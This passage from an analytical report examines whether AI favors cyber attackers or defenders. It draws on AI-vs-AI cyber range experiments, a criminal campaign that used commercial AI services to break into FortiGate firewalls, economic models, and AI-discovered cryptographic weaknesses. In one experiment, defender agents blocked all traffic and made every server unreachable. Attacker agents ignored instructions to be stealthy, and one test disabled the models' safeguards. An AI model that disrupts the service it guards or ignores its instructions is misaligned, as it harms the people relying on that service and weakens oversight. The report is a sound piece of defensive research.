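Two of the same researchers, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, later studied whole networks with a new team. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides and gave the attacker an hour to collect flags from a network of 30 computers.

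| Defense | Flags captured out of 30 | Cost of the defending agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – |
| One agent guarding one computer | 18 to 21 | about $2 |
| One agent on each computer | 0 | $63 |
| One agent with control of all 30 | 0 | $1.31 |

Guarding one computer barely helped because the attacker used the nine other web servers with the same weakness. Once the defenders covered every computer, the attack failed everywhere, as in the invasion model. The cheapest defense, a single agent with central control, was also one of the best because it could apply the same protection to all 30 machines at once.

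But the defenders on this network succeeded by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The experiment did not score uptime. These perfect results would have counted as failures under the 2025 rules for a working defense.

Two more realistic simulations gave the defender a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full description of the network. In the first, modeled on a technology company, the attacker took over 11 computers in about four hours when there was no defender. Against a defender, it took over six in 12 hours but still gained control of the company's central user accounts. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new administrator password in the record of the defender's commands.

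In the second simulation, the defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes, shut it out 16 minutes later, and lost none of 15 computers. This evidence is limited because the researchers stopped the run after seven hours, while the attacker had needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over the network with no defender present. The attackers were also easier to detect because they were noisy, despite instructions to be stealthy. Each result comes from a single run.

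The researchers then replaced the defender with alias2-mini, a much weaker model that had captured no flags as an attacker on the hour-long test networks. It protected the 30-computer network as well as Opus 4.6 had. This partly contradicts the idea that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it faces, because closing off a known set of machines takes less skill than breaking into them. The company network required more judgment, and there the weaker defender left the old passwords in place, eventually locked itself out, and lost 11 computers, as many as were lost with no defender.

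### Twelve AI systems in 466 matches

CyberArena, a larger competition run by researchers at 2077AI, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, pitted 12 AI systems against one another. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the results of 466 matches. Each match had three 20-minute rounds, with new targets in every round and patches carried over between rounds. Capturing flags, protecting flags and keeping services working counted equally.

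The researchers compared attacks on defended and undefended targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could all solve 30 of the challenges when nobody defended the targets. In the third round of live matches, their capture rates on those challenges were 52%, 37% and 35%, so AI defenders stopped about half or more of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In a domain where an attacker needs only one success, even a 35% capture rate would be far too high.

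Speed mattered as much as finding the flaw. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol captured Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own machine after 1.2. Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants of it, but installed all three repairs together only after 18.9 minutes. Across all first rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol's median time to its first patch was 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 for the others.

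Other experiments test attack and repair separately. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compares the two on five software environments, some with flaws that had no public fix, and on 209 published memory flaws and a set of cryptographic challenges. Whether AI was better at attack or repair depended on the program, the AI system and the kind of weakness. Some repairs stopped the original attack but failed against a later one, so a contest that ends after the first attack can overstate how well a patch works.

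Mayoral-Vilches reports that AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organizers had planted, plus 18 real zero-days, at about $152 per task in the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The systems also had to write repairs, but nobody was attacking the software while they worked.

### Whether stronger models change the balance

Claude Sonnet 4 is now far behind the best attackers. Balassone and colleagues had suggested that language models are naturally better at recognizing weaknesses than at inventing attacks. On Zero Energy, which had no planted route to find, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built their own tools. Both models took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the top scorer in CyberArena, failed every time.

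These results measure only the growth in attack capability. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing attackers against active defenders, but notes that such tests are much more complex and expensive.

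Nobody can yet tell whether the gap between attack and defense has widened or narrowed as models have improved. The 2025 and 2026 contests used different networks, time limits and definitions of success, so their percentages don't form a trend. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used the same attacking model in all their defended runs and varied only the defender's capability, which they lowered. Those runs therefore didn't test their claim that gains in attack are matched by equivalent gains in defense.

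CyberArena's rankings don't settle the question either. Systems that attacked well also tended to defend well, with a correlation of 0.85, but the scores are relative, like chess ratings. Two equal systems get equal scores whether both are weak or both are strong, even if strong pairs break into each other's machines far more often. The formula A/(A + D) has the same limitation.

None of these experiments was designed to raise both sides' capability together, as a test of the equal-defenders argument requires. Researchers could match weak models against equally weak ones and strong models against equally strong ones, on the same network and with uptime scored. If attackers took over a larger share of machines as the models got stronger, that would show offensive scaling, while a smaller share would show defensive scaling. CyberArena's match records could be used for a first version of this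 test, since its 12 systems differ widely in ability. A fuller test would also vary the number of machines and how long the defender must wait before a patch takes effect.

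## The 2026 FortiGate campaign and organizations with weak defenses

Every team in the matches between AI agents had a defender, but many real organizations have none. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). A firewall controls which traffic can enter an organization's network.

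### How the attackers got in and where they failed

The attackers scanned the internet for firewall login pages that administrators had left open to anyone, then tried commonly reused passwords. This worked on firewalls that required only a password, and Amazon's investigators found no sign that the attackers had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. Once in, the attackers downloaded each firewall's settings, which contain a map of the network and the passwords of staff who connect remotely. They used AI to write scripts that decrypted and sorted these files, and used the stolen passwords to get into the networks behind the firewalls.

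In several organizations, the attackers took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages staff accounts, and copied its whole database of credentials. They also targeted backup servers, which criminals often disable before encrypting a victim's files and demanding a ransom. Amazon calls this a possible step toward ransomware but reports no ransom demands.

The attackers relied on AI at every stage and used at least two commercial AI services. In one case, they gave a service the complete layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more computers on it. Amazon says the number and variety of the attackers' tools would normally suggest a well-funded development team.

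But the attackers struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. They could not compile custom exploits or work out why an attack had failed. They recorded in their notes that services were patched, the ports they needed were closed, and flaws did not apply to the versions they had found. They described one confirmed victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When they met serious resistance, they moved on to easier targets. They also left their plans, tools and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, which allowed Amazon to study the campaign in detail.

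In its account, Amazon recommends some of its own security services, but its most important advice is inexpensive and doesn't require them. It advises administrators to close the login page to the internet, use a different password for each system, and require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. These steps would have blocked the attackers' way in, and none of them requires AI. The victims could have subscribed to the same AI services as the attackers, but they were vulnerable because they had invested so little in defense.

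### Copying an attack and repeating a defense

The attackers could write their tools once and run them against every firewall they found, while each victim had to secure its own. Suppose the tools take 600 hours to write and each break-in takes another hour. Breaking into 600 firewalls then takes 1,200 hours, or two hours each. If closing the gaps takes ten hours per firewall, the defenders need 6,000 hours in total. Adding more targets lowers the attackers' average time per firewall but not the defenders'.

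Attackers could repeat an attack on many computers long before they had AI. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread by itself, encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of machines, and caused more than $4 billion in losses. But a worm does much the same thing on every machine, while AI can suggest a different plan for each network. Even so, the FortiGate attackers' plans often failed when a network was unusual.

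Defenders can sometimes reuse their work across many organizations too. A cloud software company can install a fix for all its customers at once. A firewall manufacturer could ship every new device with its login page closed to the internet and two-factor authentication turned on, protecting thousands of customers, including those with no security staff. But the manufacturer can't easily change the settings on devices that customers already own, or stop their employees from reusing passwords.

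The campaign is only partial evidence of what AI adds. Criminals were already guessing passwords automatically, and some of the 600 devices belonged to the same organizations. Amazon does not say how many firewalls the attackers tried, so their success rate is unknown. Amazon judges that the same campaign would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is the company's own assessment, but the attackers had many tools despite their limited skill, which supports it.

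### When small organizations become worth attacking

Many organizations have similar gaps. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

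This neglect was often a reasonable risk. Attacks took skill, and the few people who had it could often earn a good living legally, without risking arrest. Most organizations escaped serious attacks because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time.

In a simple version of the argument, an attack is worth making if:

p × V > c

Here p is the chance that the victim pays, V is the payment and c is the cost of the attack. If an attack costs $10,000 and has a 10% chance of getting paid, the attacker needs a victim who can pay more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $100, a victim who can pay just over $1,000 becomes worth attacking. If the victim also uses AI and halves the attacker's chance to 5%, the threshold rises only to $2,000. To restore it to $100,000, the victim would have to cut the attacker's chance from 10% to 0.1%.

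Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce attackers' costs by taking over most of the work and letting people with little training carry out attacks. They also expect it to remove clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as reused code and working hours, which would lower the risk of punishment.

Large organizations are not necessarily better at defense. The credit-reporting company Equifax had a security chief, an IT department and regular audits. In March 2017, the makers of a program it used announced a serious flaw. Equifax's staff began installing the fix immediately, but they missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it in May, stayed until the end of July, and stole records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not finished one.

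Murphy and Stone acknowledge that AI could help with this kind of problem. A tool that continuously lists every program on a network might have found the forgotten application, and other tools can look for suspicious traffic. But someone has to fit these tools to each company's unusual mix of systems, pay to run them, and act on what they find. AI that helps programmers write and check code spreads more easily, because most companies use the same few programming languages. When suppliers use AI to repair software, organizations with weak defenses therefore benefit only after installing the repairs.

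Offense-defense theory usually assumes that defenders spend more as the danger grows. Murphy and Stone argue that organizations with weak defenses often spend more only after a damaging attack. Until then, A grows while D stays the same.

### The shortage of help in October 2026

Murphy and Stone also warned that a wave of attacks could leave victims unable to hire the experts they needed. This seems to have happened in October 2026. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported sharp increases in break-ins, many between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The Israeli firm Sygnia said that on 29 October alone it turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

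Experts told Reuters that freely available AI agents had made hackers much more effective. But the figures don't show how much of the increase came from AI, or how many of the victims had weak defenses. That month's attacks also hit Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, which lost $6 billion. The firms in the survey sell security services or insurance, so they may have a reason to exaggerate demand, though a firm that turns customers away has less of one.

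Schools have been targets too. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) describes AI-automated attacks by a ransomware group called 3AM. In a survey by the security firm Semperis, 84% of ransomware victims said their attackers had used AI (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*). This figure is weak evidence, because victims often can't tell how an attacker prepared an attack.

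The shortage limits how quickly victims can raise D. An organization that decides to invest after an attack may have the money but find nobody to do the work. AI could make each expert more productive, but in October the attackers' gains exceeded whatever help it was giving the responders. According to the same report, even the criminals seemed to be struggling to keep up with the number of hacks.

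### Advantages that defenders have to use

A defender with enough time and skill has real advantages over an intruder. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that defenders have the upper hand and nine that attackers do. Five of the defenders' advantages bear directly on the FortiGate campaign, and each depends on the defender doing something:

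| Defender's advantage | What the defender has to do | What happened in the FortiGate campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design the network | Choose safe settings | Administrators left login pages open to the internet |
| Attackers must get past every layer | Make sure one failure does not open several layers | Passwords from the firewall opened the network behind it |
| Defenders can watch their own systems | Check for suspicious activity | Attackers copied whole databases of credentials, which can leave traces in the logs |
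| Defenders can limit damage and recover | Keep backups out of the attacker's reach | Attackers went after the backup servers |
| Defenders are more numerous and can share information | Act on other people's warnings | Amazon sent warnings to partners after it discovered the campaign |

Lohn's other four arguments in defenders' favor are that they can run powerful computers on their own networks, that attacks take time, that attackers risk retaliation, and that most attacks are illegal. Attackers, however, need only one success, can find targets easily, and can choose their target, timing and goal. Defenders have to keep their systems running and often need approval before they change anything. They also tend to repeat the same mistakes in many places and to rely on shared components whose failure affects everyone who uses them.

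Passing every layer is difficult only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a network has three layers and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets through all three 0.1% of the time. If one stolen password opens all three, the chance is 10%, a hundred times as high.

Attackers can make up for a low chance of success by trying more often, but Lohn notes that repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker and trace the attack to its source. These chances help only if somebody is watching and the attacker cannot start again from another address.

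Lohn is more hopeful about small organizations than Murphy and Stone are. If AI became as good as human experts and widely available, every organization could set up its defenses as well as the best-protected companies do. A small business might become harder to break into than a large one because it has a smaller attack surface. Much of the work consists of following known advice, and AI could work through long guides that would bore people, such as an American government guide to securing information systems that runs to almost 500 pages.

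The two accounts disagree mainly about how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of expertise. An AI expert could help a clinic a lot if it doesn't know which settings are dangerous, but would help less if the clinic knows and can't interrupt its appointment system to change them. Lohn counts defenders' need for reliability and approval among the attackers' advantages, and concludes that no single answer covers all of cyber conflict.

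### How attackers' AI erodes defenses

An installed defense may also become less effective as attackers adapt. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models a contest in which the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defenses already in place. For example, if a company gets better at detecting intrusions, attackers can use AI to look for ways around its detectors. If it gets better at sorting alerts, they can flood it with false ones.

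The chance of a break-in is:

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

- q₀ is the chance of a break-in before either side uses AI.
- h is the strength of attacks. It starts at 1 and rises as the attacker uses more AI.
- d is the amount of AI the defender uses.
- δ is the effectiveness of each unit of the defender's AI. It falls as the attacker uses more AI.
- s measures how much useful information the defender has about activity on its systems, which Bono calls signal.

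The adversarial discount is the share of the defender's effectiveness that the attacker's AI has removed. If δ starts at 2 and falls to 1, the discount is 50%.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine, since Bono does not estimate these quantities from data. Suppose q₀ is 20%, s is 1, and both sides use the same amount of AI, x. Let attack strength be √(1 + 2x), which rises more slowly as x grows, and let δ be 2/(1 + x), a form Bono also uses.

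| AI on each side | Attack strength | Adversarial discount | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 50% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 80% | 22.4% |
| 12 | 5.0 | 92% | 30.5% |

Equal increases in AI help the defender at first but favor the attacker once they are large enough, which is the reverse of OD-scaling. This happens because the attacker's AI cancels most of what the defender adds, while attacks keep getting stronger. The result depends on the chosen curves. If attack strength leveled off below 3, the defender would end up safer than before either side had AI. But the example shows that an early advantage for defense may not last, even when both sides' AI improves equally.

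Bono compares the two sides using an arms race ratio. This is how much one more small unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a break-in, divided by how much one more small unit of the defender's AI lowers it. A ratio below 1 favors the defender. Before either side has invested, it is:

R₀ = α / (δ₀s)

Here α is the rate at which the attacker's first AI strengthens attacks, and δ₀ is the starting value of δ. In the example, α is 1, δ₀ is 2 and s is 1, so the ratio is 0.5, which means the defender's first unit does twice as much good as the attacker's first unit does harm.

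The ratio can change as both sides invest. In the example, it rises to about 1.17 by the time each side has one unit of AI, so further equal increases help the attacker. The ratio also compares amounts of AI in use, not money spent. If the defender's AI costs three times as much to install and run as the attacker's, a dollar spent on defense could prevent less harm than a dollar spent on attack adds, even at a ratio of 0.5.

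### Why defense thins out

Most organizations have many places to defend, including email accounts, laptops, cloud services and firewalls. Bono calls each of these an attack surface, though elsewhere the term covers all of them together. If the same few analysts watch them all, each added surface leaves less attention for the others.

In the model, an organization with N places to defend has a signal of s/N^ρ at each, where s is the signal it would have with only one place to defend. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the signal at each place weakens as N grows. With ten places, each gets a tenth of s if ρ is 1, while if ρ is 0 each gets all of s no matter how many places there are.

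Sharing information between places can make up for the thinning. If someone steals an employee's email password, for example, a warning from the email system can prompt the company to check that employee's laptop and cloud account. Bono uses γ for the degree of sharing, from 0 for none to 1 for complete sharing. The starting ratio becomes:

R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

With the same values as before and ρ at 1, this gives:

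| Places to defend | No sharing (γ = 0) | A little (γ = 0.1) | Half (γ = 0.5) | Complete (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of places. With complete sharing, every place benefits from all the organization's information, so the number of places no longer affects the ratio. Even partial sharing limits the ratio, in this example to at most 0.5/γ, so sharing at a level of γ = 0.5 keeps it below 1 however large the organization becomes.

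But a favorable ratio does not make a large organization safe. Suppose each side has one unit of AI, as in the second row of the earlier table, and break-ins at different places are independent. An organization with ten places to defend then has a 96% chance of at least one break-in without sharing and an 86% chance with complete sharing, compared with 89% before either side had AI. Sharing restores the defender's small gain from AI, but the attacker still has ten places to try, so the gain helps little if a single break-in is enough to cause the loss that matters.

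How much defense thins out depends on whether people or automated systems do the monitoring. Bono expects ρ to be close to 1 when human attention is the bottleneck and closer to 0 when automated systems can cheaply cover more places. AI that investigates alerts could therefore remove much of the problem. But Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales* that the most capable AI can be expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to afford it across a whole network, while an attacker can afford to use it against one part.

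Withers also notes that the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling at least tenfold a year, so using last year's best model to cover everything may be affordable. That may not be enough if an attacker can find much more with this year's model, and Withers expects better tools to keep finding new flaws in complex software. Withers still thought in 2025 that AI had helped defenders on balance, partly because they can pool information and use the same tools openly.

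### Sharing warnings between organizations

An organization can improve how its own systems share information on its own, but it can't see attacks on other organizations. If one group tries the same passwords on firewalls in 55 countries, each victim may notice only a few odd logins. Someone who can compare records from many organizations has a better chance of recognizing the campaign.

Bono argues that organizations will share too little information, because each one bears the burden of contributing while others get most of the benefit, and will spend too much on private defenses, because some of this spending only diverts attackers to other victims. The model covers a single defender protecting several places, so these conclusions about many defenders are not derived from it. Bono says explicitly that nobody has derived the outcome for a population of defenders who make their own choices.

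The claim about excessive private spending is the more doubtful of the two. The FortiGate attackers moved on when they met good defenses, which fits Bono's account. But they also scanned for login pages automatically, and an attacker who can try everyone with little effort has less need to choose between victims. In that case, a company that secures its login page protects itself without sending many extra attacks to others.

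Private defense can also protect other organizations. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models institutions that can pass harm to one another through their connected AI systems. In the model, each institution spends too little on prevention because it ignores some of the harm it could pass on. Stronger defenses at one organization may divert attackers to others, but they can also keep attackers from using that organization to reach the ones connected to it. Which effect is larger depends on how freely attackers can choose targets and how closely the targets are connected.

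Sharing also has technical limits. It works best against attacks that leave traces in several places, so an attacker may switch to a simpler attack that leaves fewer. It can't prevent the initial harm when a trusted supplier unknowingly sends all its customers a compromised update, but it may help them detect what the attacker does next.

Amazon shared technical details of the FortiGate campaign with its partners but warned that automatic checks for the attackers' tools would have limited value, because security testers use many of the same programs. Someone at each organization still has to decide whether a suspicious login belongs to a tester or an intruder. A small organization with no security staff could give that job to an AI agent, but someone would first have to install the agent and give it permission to block logins.

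## Weaknesses in cryptography that everyone shares

The FortiGate victims could have kept the attackers out by changing a few settings. Changing settings doesn't help when the weakness is in the mathematics that protects the connection, and everyone who uses that mathematics has the same weakness.

Cryptography is used mainly for encryption, which hides a message from anyone who lacks the key, and for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or made a program. The methods that let strangers communicate securely over the internet depend on mathematical problems that appear very hard to solve. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. People trust them because experts have failed to solve them for decades, and AI makes expert attempts much cheaper.

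### How a mathematical weakness differs from a software flaw

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview first found ordinary programming mistakes in several widely used cryptographic libraries. Maintainers can correct such a mistake, and other libraries may never have contained it. But a weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, even if the program's developers made no mistakes.

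Flaws in software such as curl and mathematical weaknesses in cryptography can both reach billions of devices, but the mathematical weaknesses are harder to repair. Both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm, and some devices have the old one built into their chips. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that the parts of a device that check its basic software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

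Repair can also come too late. A new algorithm protects future messages, but a spy who stored earlier encrypted traffic can still read it after learning how to break the old algorithm. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

In the model of the search for software flaws, a shared algorithm with one weakness corresponds to N = 1. Once both sides have found the weakness, the attacker can exploit it in the systems that still use the algorithm. These are a share 1 − u of all systems, where u is the share that has replaced it. Better AI for searching then gives the defender no further help.

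### HAWK and the RSA records

HAWK was a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break RSA and most other signature schemes in use. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review.

Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped it organize its work. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, but they had not settled whether this was possible. One copy of the model dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it.

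The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No product had to change, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

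The RSA records of September 2026 came from better use of known methods. RSA challenge numbers are published for people to factor, and the record had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

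When everyone's computers get faster, defenders can usually stay ahead of attackers easily. By the standard formula for the best published factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit number, a common size today, takes tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit one. If everyone's computers become a thousand times faster, defenders can use longer keys that more than cancel the attackers' gain. Cryptography therefore normally shows strong defensive scaling, the reverse of missile defense. A mathematical weakness is dangerous because it can change the formula this advantage depends on.

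### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

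They said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. The NSA and two other US agencies said more narrowly that the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a threat to a few valuable targets. The NSA also called the discoveries a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards at once.

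Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026), its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but that there was "no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. But the American agencies expect AI with such abilities to reach criminals and hostile states eventually, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

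Outsiders can't check these assurances while the details are secret, but the assurances are plausible because a mathematical advance often makes an attack easier without making it practical. Knodel (2026) makes this point in *How to Respond*, and the larger versions of HAWK are an example. But whether the threat stays remote also depends on how quickly people can improve the first attack.

Several cryptographers suspect that one of the affected algorithms involves P-256, a standard elliptic curve that websites use to prove their identity. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that the AI companies and the NSA have not confirmed this. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which had not seen the findings, understood that they included a substantial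 advance in attacks that need no quantum computer. If so, defenders can't count on having the years it may take to build a quantum computer.

A single weakness in P-256 could affect many websites. Certificate authorities sign the certificates that browsers use to verify that websites are genuine. In November, authorities using P-256 keys signed 173.2 million of 629.3 million new certificates, or 27.5%. An attacker who recovered one authority's key could forge certificates even for websites that had never dealt with that authority, because browsers generally accept certificates for any website from any authority they trust. A website that replaces its own certificate therefore isn't fully protected while browsers still trust the weak key.

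Browser makers can fix this part for everyone. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, just over three months after the announcement. Websites can switch to certificates from authorities that use RSA or a longer elliptic-curve key. This is a stopgap, since a large quantum computer could break those keys too.

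### Why replacement takes years

Most of the move to post-quantum standards will take much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish their critical systems sooner. Other targets are later:

| Who has to switch | Target |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030 |
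| Britain's highest-priority systems | Start of 2031 |
| All British systems covered by NCSC guidance | 2035 |

Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) gives Google's date. An executive order brought the US federal deadline forward from 2035, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. The NCSC has kept its existing timetable, but Whitehouse stressed that the dates "aren't optional".

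By 2028, British organizations are only supposed to have found where they use cryptography and made a first plan, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. AI could help them search their code and rewrite some of it, but it can't replace a chip in a power station's controller. The remediation problem that slowed software patching is therefore worse for cryptography.

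Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and automatic updates will bring it to many more users. Post-quantum signatures are further behind. The Chrome team is still testing a post-quantum replacement for today's website certificates and expects certificate authorities to offer it early in 2027.

Encryption and signatures also need protection by different dates. Suppose an attacker has been recording a hospital's traffic for years, each record must stay secret for ten years, and the attacker learns how to break the old algorithms five years from now. The damage then depends on when the hospital switches:

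| Hospital finishes switching | Years of still-secret traffic exposed | Years in which the attacker can forge signatures |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 6 | 0 |
| In 4 years | 9 | 0 |
| In 9 years | 14 | 4 |

A head start can prevent forgery completely, but it can only limit the loss of recorded secrets. A hospital that switches within a year has four years to spare on signatures, but it still loses the secrecy of six years of traffic, including five years from before it heard about the weakness.

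### How long a discovery stays exclusive

The December discoveries went well for defenders partly because access was unequal. The companies had models that nobody else could use, they wanted the weaknesses repaired, and they could consult the government about when to disclose them. If everyone had received the same models on the same day, a hostile intelligence service could have found a weakness first, kept it secret, and read other people's messages while they saw no reason to hurry to repair it.

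A defender may also find a weakness and have reasons to keep it secret. Princeton CITP's *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015) proposed that the NSA had exploited a weakness in a common method of agreeing on keys while doing little to get it fixed. This was a hypothesis, but the NSA does have conflicting roles, since it both gathers intelligence and protects American computers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, neither was the only one to know about it for long. If they found different ones, there are at least two such weaknesses, and at least two companies have models that can find them. Either way, a third laboratory with a comparable model could plausibly find one too.

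Even modest chances of rediscovery add up over a long migration. Suppose four other laboratories have equally good models, and each has an independent 30% chance per year of finding a particular weakness. The chance that at least one finds it is 76% within a year and 99.7% within four years. Real laboratories may search in similar ways, and that correlation would change these figures, but a weakness would need very low odds of rediscovery to stay secret until 2035.

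Someone might also steal the method. The Financial Times found that neither company's security was good enough to stop state espionage, according to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). The companies say they have since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Defenders also give away information through their precautions. The public warning showed other researchers that there was something to find, and the browser makers' sudden move away from P-256 suggested where to look. Saying nothing would have given fewer clues, but everyone else would have had no reason to speed up.

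The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument is persuasive if others are close to making them, but a pause would make more sense if attackers would catch up mainly by stealing results.

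### Removing a weakness for good

Once a system stops accepting a weak algorithm, an attacker can no longer use that weakness to forge signatures or read new messages, however good the attacker's AI becomes. Defenders therefore have to replace each weak algorithm only once, whereas a missile defense has to stop every new salvo.

AI can also catch a weakness before anyone depends on the algorithm, as it did with HAWK. Human reviewers had done the same with SIKE, an earlier candidate for a post-quantum standard, which they broke with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. AI makes such reviews faster and could extend them to the many less-studied algorithms in use around the world.

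Better AI can help defenders when they search an algorithm for weaknesses before adopting it, but it helps attackers when the algorithm is already in use and nobody can replace it quickly. Suppose an algorithm has a hidden weakness that a search finds with probability x. If defenders search before adoption, the chance that they miss the weakness and an equally capable attacker finds it is x(1 − x), as in the model of software flaws. That chance falls from 25% to 9% as x rises from 50% to 90%. If the algorithm is already in use and can't be replaced quickly, the attacker's chance of having a usable weakness is x, so it rises from 50% to 90%.

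The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks AI has become good at breaking cryptography at an ideal moment, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway and those that survive AI attacks will be more trustworthy. He thinks this holds as long as AI doesn't undermine all the hard problems on which cryptography relies.

Verifying new attacks could slow defenders down. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK was easy to verify because anyone could run it, but that subtler results still need experts. Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The attack does not threaten full AES, but a government would want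 the same confidence before telling a whole industry to replace an algorithm.

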